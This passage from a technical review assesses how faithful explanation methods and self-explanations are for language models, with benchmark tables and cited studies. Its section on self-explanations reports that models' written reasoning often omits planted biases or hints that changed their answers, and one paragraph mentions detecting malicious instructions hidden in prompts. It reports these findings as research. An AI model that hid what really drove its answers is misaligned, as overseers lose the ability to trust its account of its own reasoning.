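| LFM2 (2.6 billion) | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
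| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |

The win rates don't fall steadily with model size. With deletion, the average win rate over the four tasks is 60% for both the smallest model and the largest, and it peaks at 76% for Qwen. The models also differ in training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

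The choice between deletion and replacement can reverse the result. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention is clearly better than random with deletion (86.4%) but worse than random with replacement (42.6%). Basu and Chakraborty treat 55% as the threshold for positive evidence, and in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement moves attention across it. For Qwen, the two methods give almost identical results on e-SNLI, which makes those results much more convincing.

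Basu and Chakraborty also tested gradients. Across both methods, 18 of the 56 results with deletion were below 50%, meaning the explanation did worse than random tokens. Fourteen of the 18 came from gradients, which often ranked a word such as "a" above the adjectives in a film review. But nine of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, so chance may explain some of them.

Some of the bad results may also be due more to the model than to the method. In a check of different prompts, GPT-2 got 31% to 34% of e-SNLI answers right, about the same as guessing among three options. Rewording the prompt moved the gradient win rate from 14.7% to 68.6%. If a model isn't doing the task, it is unclear what a good explanation would show. Kamp and colleagues found a similar problem with classifiers that had learned nothing. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every attribution method, including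 plain gradients, which had the strongest bias towards particular positions.

Replacing words with a placeholder gives still worse results on GPT-2 than deleting them. Attention's win rate on SST-2 was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with an unknown-word marker. Someone who reused a masking test from BERT could easily conclude that attention no longer works as an explanation on generative models.

### The BERT results and the language-model results

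Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT, an older classifier, but its results can't be compared directly with those for newer language models because they use a different measure. For BERT, they report the share of examples on which an explanation was significantly better than random, rather than a win rate. LIME's share was 11.4% on SST-2. On IMDB, the share was 57.4% for gradients and 33.2% for attention. All other results across the five datasets were 0%.

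LIME's 11.4% is the share of examples on which it did significantly better than random, while the language model's 60% is a win rate, so the two figures don't show that explanations improved. A method that outscores 80 of 100 random sets on every example has an 80% win rate, but it may not be significantly better than random on any of them. The significance test is also very strict. For BERT, Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. They also corrected for testing many examples at once. If they applied the correction across all 500 examples in a dataset, none could count as significant unless at least 50 did. LIME could then have outscored every random set on 40 examples and still be listed at 0%.

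The results don't include LIME on the language models, so they can't show whether LIME got worse. They do show that some well-known methods had trouble passing a strict test on BERT, a model released in 2018.

### Changing only the test

In another part of the same work, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much individual steps in the written reasoning of ten recent language models mattered to the final answer on six tasks. To isolate the effect of the test, they judged the same reasoning by two standards. The lenient standard follows ERASER and requires a raw score above 0.5. The strict one requires a win rate of at least 55% against randomly chosen steps.

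The two verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, or 44%. In 49 of those 53, or 92%, ERASER's verdict was positive. For example, with Llama-70B on SST-2, the raw comprehensiveness score was 0.86, but the win rate was 20%. Removing almost any steps damaged the answer, so the high raw score didn't show that the explanation had found the important ones.

About 41% of the cases would pass the lenient test and fail the strict one, with no change in the model or the explanation. The effect is large, but it depends partly on the two cutoffs, which Basu and Chakraborty chose themselves. The result also applies to reasoning steps rather than to the word scores that SHAP or LIME produce.

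Researchers could have applied the strict test to older explanations at the time, because Samek and colleagues and the ERASER paper had already compared explanations with random ones.

Studies of self-explanations, the accounts that models write of their own answers, mostly find that larger models explain themselves better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models state what change to the input would have changed their answer. Faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its self-explanation. The explanations helped more as models got larger in the Qwen 3 family, and generally in the Gemma 3 family, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models. Greater size may therefore improve self-explanations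 only up to some level of capability. Self-explanations are a newer kind of explanation, however, and SHAP could still get worse as they improve.

### Older attribution methods on Llama and Mistral

The most direct evidence on the older methods comes from Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). They tested six of these methods on Llama and Mistral models, including one with 70 billion parameters, but not LIME or SHAP.

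They first fixed a flaw in an earlier test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so it looks better. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while saliency kept 21. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and saliency got 0.087, even though the random scores contained no information about the model.

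Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to one power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 keep 1.5 of three words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which keeps about one word and leaves the order unchanged. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

Instead of following one answer's probability, they measure how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift:

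sufficiency = (shift with blank input − shift with the important words kept) ÷ shift with blank input

comprehensiveness = shift with the important words removed ÷ shift with blank input

Higher is better for both. If blanking the input causes a shift of 0.8, and keeping only the important words causes a shift of 0.2, sufficiency is 0.75. These are the averages over five datasets, with sufficiency first and comprehensiveness second:

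| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 / 0.779 | 0.365 / 0.499 | 0.510 / 0.377 |
| Attention | 0.493 / 0.768 | 0.461 / 0.507 | 0.619 / 0.416 |
| Saliency | 0.500 / 0.878 | 0.467 / 0.490 | 0.603 / 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 / 0.864 | 0.458 / 0.499 | 0.601 / 0.366 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 / 0.878 | 0.467 / 0.493 | 0.595 / 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 / 0.887 | 0.460 / 0.517 | 0.590 / 0.370 |
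| Value zeroing | 0.495 / 0.766 | 0.463 / 0.516 | 0.593 / 0.378 |

All six methods did better than random on sufficiency, on all three models. Their comprehensiveness results were much weaker. On the 70-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients, input × gradient and DeepLIFT scored slightly below random, and value zeroing scored about the same as random.

The two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, allow a rough comparison by size. On sufficiency, every method's lead over random was slightly larger on the 70-billion model. On comprehensiveness, the four gradient-based methods (saliency, integrated gradients, input × gradient and DeepLIFT) lost most or all of their lead on the larger model, while attention and value zeroing improved. One dataset of yes-or-no questions distorts the smaller model's comprehensiveness averages, because scores on that dataset are around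 2 while scores on the others are below 1. Without it, attention and value zeroing would also beat random on the smaller model, but the gradient methods' lead would still shrink on the larger one.

This is some evidence that gradient methods do worse on a larger generative model, at least when the test removes important words. But the result depends on how the model can respond to the removal. In a variation of the test on the smaller Llama, Huang and Chan froze the attention pattern from the original text, so the model couldn't shift its attention to the remaining words. All six methods then did better than random on both measures. The scores in the ordinary test may be low partly because the model could get the same information from other words, just as the loan model in the previous section could use repayments in place of debt.

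Huang and Chan also introduce their own method, Grad-ELLM, which had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. Its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they chose the number of layers it uses for each model and dataset based on how well it did on this same kind of test.

In two of Huang and Chan's five datasets, the models write open-ended text, either answering questions about stories or continuing biographies. On comprehensiveness, the older methods did better on this free text than on classification. They beat random in 28 of 36 combinations of method, model and dataset on free text, and in 22 of 54 on classification. This suggests that free text isn't the main problem, though some of the margins are tiny and Mistral's results on the biographies were mostly poor. Huang and Chan scored the text at every fifth token, treating what the model had already written as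 given. The older methods may therefore be reasonably good at finding which words influenced the next token, but this doesn't tell a reader why the model wrote the reply as a whole.

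## What is harder about explaining generated text

Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads a long credit file and writes a one-page recommendation that ends "I would refuse this loan." A classifier would have returned one score, which SHAP or LIME could divide among the entries in the file. To explain the recommendation, someone first has to decide which part of the page to explain. The assistant could also have written a different page from the same file, or relied on something it learned in training that isn't in the file. These differences are the best evidence that explanation itself became harder, although researchers have found workable ways to handle several of them.

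### Choosing what to explain

An attribution method needs a number to divide. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the term "scalarizer" for a rule that turns text into a number. One of their scalarizers keeps the original reply fixed and measures how likely the model would be to write it again from an altered prompt:

score = sum of the log probabilities of the reply's tokens ÷ number of tokens

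The model calculates each token's probability from the altered prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply. If the reply is a single token, the score is that token's log probability, which researchers already explain for text classifiers, so classification is the one-token case of the same problem.

In longer replies, an entry's apparent importance can depend on how much of the text the explanation covers. Suppose removing one entry from the credit file lowers the probability of the word "refuse" from 0.5 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. The word's log probability falls by 1.6, which averages to 0.32 per token over a five-token sentence but only 0.004 over a 400-token page. Both figures are correct, but the entry looks decisive in an explanation of the sentence and irrelevant in an explanation of the page.

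Many companies let outsiders see a model's text but not its probabilities. In that case, Monteiro Paes and colleagues alter the prompt and measure how similar the new reply is to the original. They tried several similarity measures, which produced different explanations. Rankings of the parts of the input from two of the measures had a correlation of 0.75 for one combination of model and dataset and 0.83 for another. Similarity measures can also miss a reversal in meaning, since "I would refuse this loan" and "I would approve this loan" differ by one word.

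*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user pick any passage of the reply, such as a sentence, and explains the probability of that passage given the prompt and the reply so far. This is precise, but holding the earlier text fixed can hide a cause. Suppose the recommendation first reports three missed payments and later refuses the loan because of them. If a tester removes the payment record from the file, the earlier text still mentions the missed payments, so the refusal stays likely and the payment record gets a low score even though it caused the refusal.

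Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish the text that caused a statement from the text that supports it. If the assistant misreads a date, nothing in the file supports its statement, but the misread line caused it. Methods that train or prompt chatbots to cite sources usually aim for text that supports the statement, so a correct citation doesn't show which text the model used.

### Different replies to the same prompt

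The probabilities a model assigns to a fixed reply don't depend on random sampling, so a tester who can see them needs only one run for each altered prompt. If only the text is visible, the tester has to estimate rates from many replies.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Comparing just one reply to each version could easily have hidden this pattern.

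In their main experiments, Matton and colleagues collected 50 replies to each version of a question. With 50 replies, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a difference of less than 18 points between two versions could be chance. Removing each of 12 sentences in turn would take 13 versions of the prompt, including the original, and 650 replies. Matton and colleagues get more precise estimates from the same number of replies by assuming that similar details, such as the genders in different questions, have effects of similar size. An ordinary classifier needs only one run per version because it returns its exact score.

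### Answers from memory

A deletion test assumes that removing text also removes the information in it. Suppose a prompt includes an article about France, and the model answers that the capital is Paris. Deleting the sentence that names Paris probably won't change the answer, because the model learned the fact in training, so the test gives the sentence a score near zero.

This score is correct in one sense, since the answer didn't depend on the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat such a result as useful, because a statement with no source in the prompt may have come from training. But the model may also have taken the answer from the article, even though it could have produced the same answer from training alone.

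Older classifiers could also fall back on other evidence. In the film review example, the model could still use "moving" after a tester removed "superb". But both words were in the input, so removing both showed that the model depended on them. Deleting text from a prompt can't remove what a generative model has stored in its weights. A tester can partly get around this by changing the fact instead of deleting it. If the article now names Lyon as the capital and the model answers Lyon, the model was using the article.

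Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, ran into this problem when they had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They chose a sentence from each biography, used an explanation method to select the facts behind it, and had the model write the biography again. They scored how well the new text supported the original sentence on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 scored 0.620 with only the selected facts and still scored 0.512 without them.

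Rezaee and colleagues attribute the high second score to the model's memory. Their scoring formula may be part of the reason, because it weighs support against contradiction and ignores neutral text, so a new biography that leaves out the topic doesn't have to score near zero.

### Words that work together

One score per word can also hide how words combine. Suppose a model's probability that a review is positive is 0.5 for blank text, 0.9 for "good" alone, 0.4 for "not" alone and 0.1 for "not good". Adding "good" to blank text raises the probability by 0.4, but adding it after "not" lowers it by 0.3. SHAP averages the two changes and gives "good" a score of 0.05, which makes an important word look almost irrelevant. The same calculation gives "not" a score of −0.45.

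An interaction score measures what the pair does beyond the separate effects of its words:

0.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.7

This example involves a classifier, so the problem is not new, but long prompts make it worse. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm, SPEX, as the first robust way to score interactions among about 1,000 features. SPEX depends on the assumption that only a small share of the possible combinations matter.

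Whole sentences may interact less than words do. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica using mainly two sentences from its prompt. The effect of removing both is close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so one score for each sentence describes the result well. Their method also predicted the effects of removing sentences well when questions required facts from several documents, where interactions should be more common. None of this work measures whether interactions are stronger in generative models than in older classifiers.

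### The cost of exact SHAP

Exact SHAP covers every combination of features, so each extra feature doubles the number of runs.

| Input | Features | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Loan form | 10 fields | 1,024 |
| Short prompt, by sentence | 12 sentences | 4,096 |
| Larger credit model | 30 fields | about 1.1 billion |
| Long prompt, by token | 1,000 tokens | 2 to the power of 1,000, or about 10 to the power of 301 |
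| Small photograph, by pixel | 50,176 pixels | about 10 to the power of 15,104 |

The exponential growth in feature combinations has been a problem since SHAP was introduced. Exact calculation was already infeasible for photographs and many credit models, so Lundberg and Lee offered approximations in their original paper, and researchers who explained photographs often scored large patches instead of pixels. A long prompt has far more features than a loan form but far fewer than a photograph, so the number of combinations can't by itself explain why a method would work on image classifiers and fail on chatbots.

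Each run takes longer on a large language model than on a credit model. If a credit model takes a thousandth of a second per run, the 1,024 runs for the loan form take about a second. If a language model takes one second per run, the 4,096 runs for 12 sentences take about 68 minutes. LIME doesn't need an exponential number of runs, but by default it runs the model on thousands of altered copies of the input, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider prohibitive for language models.

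They reduce the number of runs in three ways. Their version of SHAP tests combinations only among neighbouring parts of the text. If it looks one word to either side, each word needs at most eight combinations, and 1,000 words need at most 8,000. Their version of LIME limits the number of altered copies to a multiple of the number of parts, such as ten copies per sentence, and changes only a few parts at a time.

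The third way is to start with large pieces of text and divide only the important ones. Suppose a prompt has 40 sentences of 25 words each. Removing each word in turn takes 1,000 runs of the model. Removing each sentence in turn, and then each word of the two most important sentences, takes 90.

These savings all depend on assumptions. For example, the neighbourhood version of SHAP can miss a condition at the start of a contract that changes the meaning of a clause at the end.

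### How much the adapted methods recover

ContextCite is similar to LIME, but it removes whole sentences from the prompt and explains the probability of the chosen statement. Its fitting procedure favours explanations in which most sentences score zero. In the Antarctica example, 32 altered versions of the 98-sentence prompt were enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 and Phi-3 with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions and news summaries. With 32 altered prompts, it consistently matched or beat attention, gradients, semantic similarity and removing one sentence at a time. One of their tests measures causal faithfulness by checking whether the scores predict which random removals will affect the statement most. ContextCite, which is very similar to the 2016 method LIME, did well on this test.

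ContextCite also helped find malicious instructions hidden in a document. It ranked them as the most influential part of the prompt more than 95% of the time. But that is a fairly easy case, because a successful attack usually has one strong cause.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their adapted methods with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text. They removed up to 20% of the input in order of importance and measured how much the output changed. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable.

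| Task and model | Adapted LIME | Adapted SHAP | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

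The adapted methods did better than PartitionSHAP, the older tool, in every row of the table. The improvement was large on DistilBart, which has 306 million parameters, but small on Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion, so the older tool didn't collapse on the larger model. However, the table has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how good any of the methods are in absolute terms.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners. Significantly more of them thought an explanation was faithful when it used a similarity measure than when it used the model's own probabilities, though the automated tests had not shown this advantage. The researchers acknowledge that the survey measures perceived rather than actual faithfulness.

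A tester who has the model's weights can avoid repeated runs by using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in each layer must add up to that score. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to attention layers, using about as much computation as a single backward pass.

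Achtibat and colleagues report that their attribution method, AttnLRP, was more faithful than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that it did slightly worse than integrated gradients in all ten comparisons, but those comparisons tested how well methods find important components inside a model rather than important words in a prompt.

Rezaee and colleagues designed their method for language models that return only text. They first train a small network to recognise which prompts and replies belong together, then a second network to pick the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the reply. Once trained, the second network explains new replies without running the language model again.

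They measured faithfulness as the score with only the selected sentences minus the score without them, so higher is better. These are the results for the Llama 3.1 biographies, using the score for support and a second score based on the model's probabilities:

| How the sentences were selected | Support | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.244 | −0.180 |
| By Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.147 |
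| By the new method | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| By an adapted LIME | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| By matching words | 0.060 | 0.725 |

The adapted LIME did better than the new method on both measures. Word matching, which does not use the model, did best on the second. The biographies mostly restate the facts in the prompt, so the source of a sentence is easy to find without knowing anything about the model.

For each of four ways of selecting sentences, the support score for a second model, Gemma 2, is exactly 0.180 higher than Llama's with only those sentences and exactly 0.060 higher without them. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by the same amounts all four times, so someone should replicate these results before anyone relies on them.

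The new method's main advantage is that it needs no runs of the language model after training. Training took 20,000 runs, while LIME needed 1,000 for each prompt, so the new method matches LIME's total after 20 prompts. It would take 625 prompts to match a method that needs only 32 runs per prompt, as ContextCite did. Unlike ContextCite, however, the new method does not need the model's probabilities.

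Once the user chooses a sentence in the generated text, the adapted methods can offer much of what LIME offered for a classifier, a tested estimate of how parts of the input affected the output. Those parts are usually sentences or phrases instead of single words. The methods can't choose the sentence for the user or trace an answer to what the model learned in training.

### Explanations that models write themselves

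Many complaints about the explainability of language models, including one by Guo, Wu and Yiu, are about self-explanations, which older classifiers did not produce. A common kind of self-explanation is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

The best-known evidence against trusting models' explanations of their own answers comes from a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who planted biases in prompts. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for it. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

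Matton and colleagues found the same kind of omission in the nursing example, where GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender. To measure such omissions, they used another model to identify the details in each question and change or remove them one at a time. They calculated the correlation between each detail's effect on the answers and how often the explanations mentioned it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations accurately reflected how much each detail mattered relative to the others.

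In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model is asked which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help with measurements. Wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the model to avoid such choices, in which case its explanations left out the effect of a safeguard rather than a prejudice.

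### Reasoning models and hints

Newer models are often trained to reason at length before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models by adding hints, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the metadata, to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

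In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs that included one. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

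The higher rates are encouraging, but they depend on the counting method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance. He also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. They may, but a short final answer would omit much of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword can show that a model noticed a hint without showing that it admitted using it.

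How often a model reports a hint also depends on the kind of hint. According to Young, another team gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single average across all hints would hide that difference.

### Conflicting results on model size

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested chain of thought by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots, then checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lanham's team found larger models' reasoning to be less faithful.

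Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that larger models generally gave more faithful explanations. They asked models for explanations that could be checked. In one example, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant with a biology degree and is then asked to edit the résumé so that it would accept the applicant. It changes the degree to computer science. The researchers give the edited résumé to the model in a separate conversation, and the explanation passes if the model accepts the applicant.

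The two results don't have to contradict each other, because the tests measure different things. Suppose a small model needs written working to multiply 17 by 24, while a large one can get 408 without it. Removing the working changes only the small model's answer, so the small model scores better on Lanham's test. But the large model may be better at predicting how a change to a résumé would affect its own decision, which Madsen's test measures.

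Neither trend is universal. Madsen and colleagues found exceptions among the Falcon models, and their results depended heavily on the task. For the largest Llama 2 model, edited texts were consistently faithful only for film reviews, and lists of important words only for two other tasks. In the experiments by Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on questions about social bias, higher than the more advanced Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.62) and GPT-4o (0.56). But each score came from only 30 questions, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The 2026 studies of counterfactual self-explanations and of predicting a model's behaviour, described in the previous section, mostly support the trend Madsen and colleagues found.

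### Checking the tests themselves

A low score can also come from a bad test. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) checked seven tests of self-explanations by creating cases where one explanation was known to deserve a higher score than another. It did this by changing the information a model relied on, mostly by adding new statements to its prompt. For example, one version of a model treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first version, a good test should score "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer". Random guessing would be right half the time.

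Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks and two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The most reliable test rewords the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It picked the right explanation between 51% and 61% of the time, and was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight combinations of task and model. One of Lanham's tests, which replaces the reasoning with dots, was right 82% of the time for Qwen on questions like the one about Rihanna, but only 28% for Gemma. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than guessing.

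Some of the lowest results exaggerate the problem. One test inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. It scored zero in all eight combinations. But Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no test will often give the good and bad explanations the same verdict. A score of zero can therefore mean that the test always tied, rather than that it rated the bad explanations higher. In the test with dots, switching from a yes-or-no verdict to a measure of changes in probability raised the result for Qwen on the Rihanna-type questions from 0.8% to 82%.

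The check also depends on the model adopting the altered beliefs. On one task, about countries and their capitals, the model gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability less than half the time, which suggests that it often kept its original belief. If so, the explanation counted as faithful may have been the wrong one.

These problems weaken the evidence from tests that interfere with a model's reasoning, including Lanham's result on model size. They matter less for the findings of Turpin and Matton, who changed something in the question and found that the answers shifted but the explanations didn't mention the change. But an omission shows only that an explanation is incomplete, and the reasons it does give may still have influenced the answer.

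## Mechanistic methods measured by their own standard

Mechanistic researchers ask for explanations that identify the components behind a behaviour and remain accurate under interventions on those components. They run such interventions, and their best-known circuit in a language model has held up fairly well since 2022. But it failed the hardest test its discoverers set, and some of the field's most popular tools score almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

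### The indirect-object circuit

Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small nearly always assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John". This task is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained the model's choice with 26 of its 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words.

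In their account, one group of heads detects that "John" appears twice. A second group, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), carries this information to the end of the prompt. There, the information steers a third group, the name movers, away from John, so they copy "Mary" into the output. Separate experiments support these steps. For example, when Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover that attended to a single name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

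On average, GPT-2 scores the correct name 3.56 points higher than the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the gap was still about 3.10 points, or 87% of the original. The circuit also helped them find a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. After they added the sentence "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

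The circuit did worse on completeness, which requires it to keep matching the model as researchers remove the same components from both. It still matched well when they removed components at random or in whole groups. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging removals, they found some that left the two 3.09 points apart, almost as much as the model's full preference for the correct name. They also found that a simpler circuit, without the backup heads, was about as faithful as theirs, so the 87% is weak evidence that they had found every component that matters.

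The circuit also leaves out the model's MLP layers, which process each word separately. Removing all of them except the first makes GPT-2 unable to do the task, but Wang and colleagues left the layers' role to later work.

Later results mostly support what the circuit does include. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes the same behaviour using sparse autoencoder features instead of whole heads, and those features correspond closely to the groups that Wang and colleagues named. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses interchange interventions on heads at the last word of the prompt to find the smallest set that reaches a score of 0.9. That set is three of the four S-inhibition heads, as no single head scores above 0.073 and no pair scores above 0.466. In five copies of the model that other researchers had trained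 from different random starting points, two or three heads were enough even for a score of 0.95.

This is good evidence that a few heads control the choice, but it doesn't explain how the whole model does the task.

### One circuit with several scores

The 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found no two were the same. A tester can replace a head's whole output or only the signal it sends to one other component. The replacement can be an average or the activity from another prompt, and the tester can apply it at every word or only at some.

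These choices considerably changed the indirect-object circuit's score when Miller and colleagues re-tested it. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage than the full model did.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives another example. With activity from corrupted prompts in all the other heads, the circuit's preference for the correct name was 4.11 points, compared with 3.55 for the full model. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 116%. The paper instead sets the zero point at −3.55, the score when every head receives corrupted activity:

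(4.11 + 3.55) ÷ (3.55 + 3.55) = 1.08, or 108%

The same 26 heads can therefore score 87%, 108% or 116%.

A score above 100% can mean that a circuit leaves out components that make the answer less likely. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48, or 348%, on sentences that readers tend to misinterpret at first. The paper concludes that the circuit probably misses many features that favour the wrong interpretation.

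The score also depends on whether the points are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's preference is 4 points on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the points first gives 2 ÷ 2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged the points first, which gave a lower score than the alternative. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

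Some of this variation is legitimate. Setting a head's output to zero also erases the information that the next word should be a name, while replacing the output with its average preserves it. The two methods therefore test slightly different tasks, and Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers state which task they mean. Researchers who delete pixels or mask words have had the same problem for years, and moving the intervention inside the network didn't solve it.

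### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did the same for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies with randomised weights.

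They trained SAEs on the trained and random versions of each model and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A second language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. That model was then given texts with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test could detect some failures, since scores were close to chance when every occurrence of a word got a new random code. It also separated trained from random networks better on the smaller models.

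The descriptions of features in the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still receives different inputs for different words, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one word. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The SAEs may therefore have found things that the trained models had learned, but the usual score didn't show it.

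That score measures whether a description fits a feature's activity, not whether the feature affects the model's output. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also includes a causal test, in which a researcher copies selected features from the word "Tokyo" into "Paris". Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The test's score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

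Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These are their headline results:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with near-random directions |
|---|---|---|
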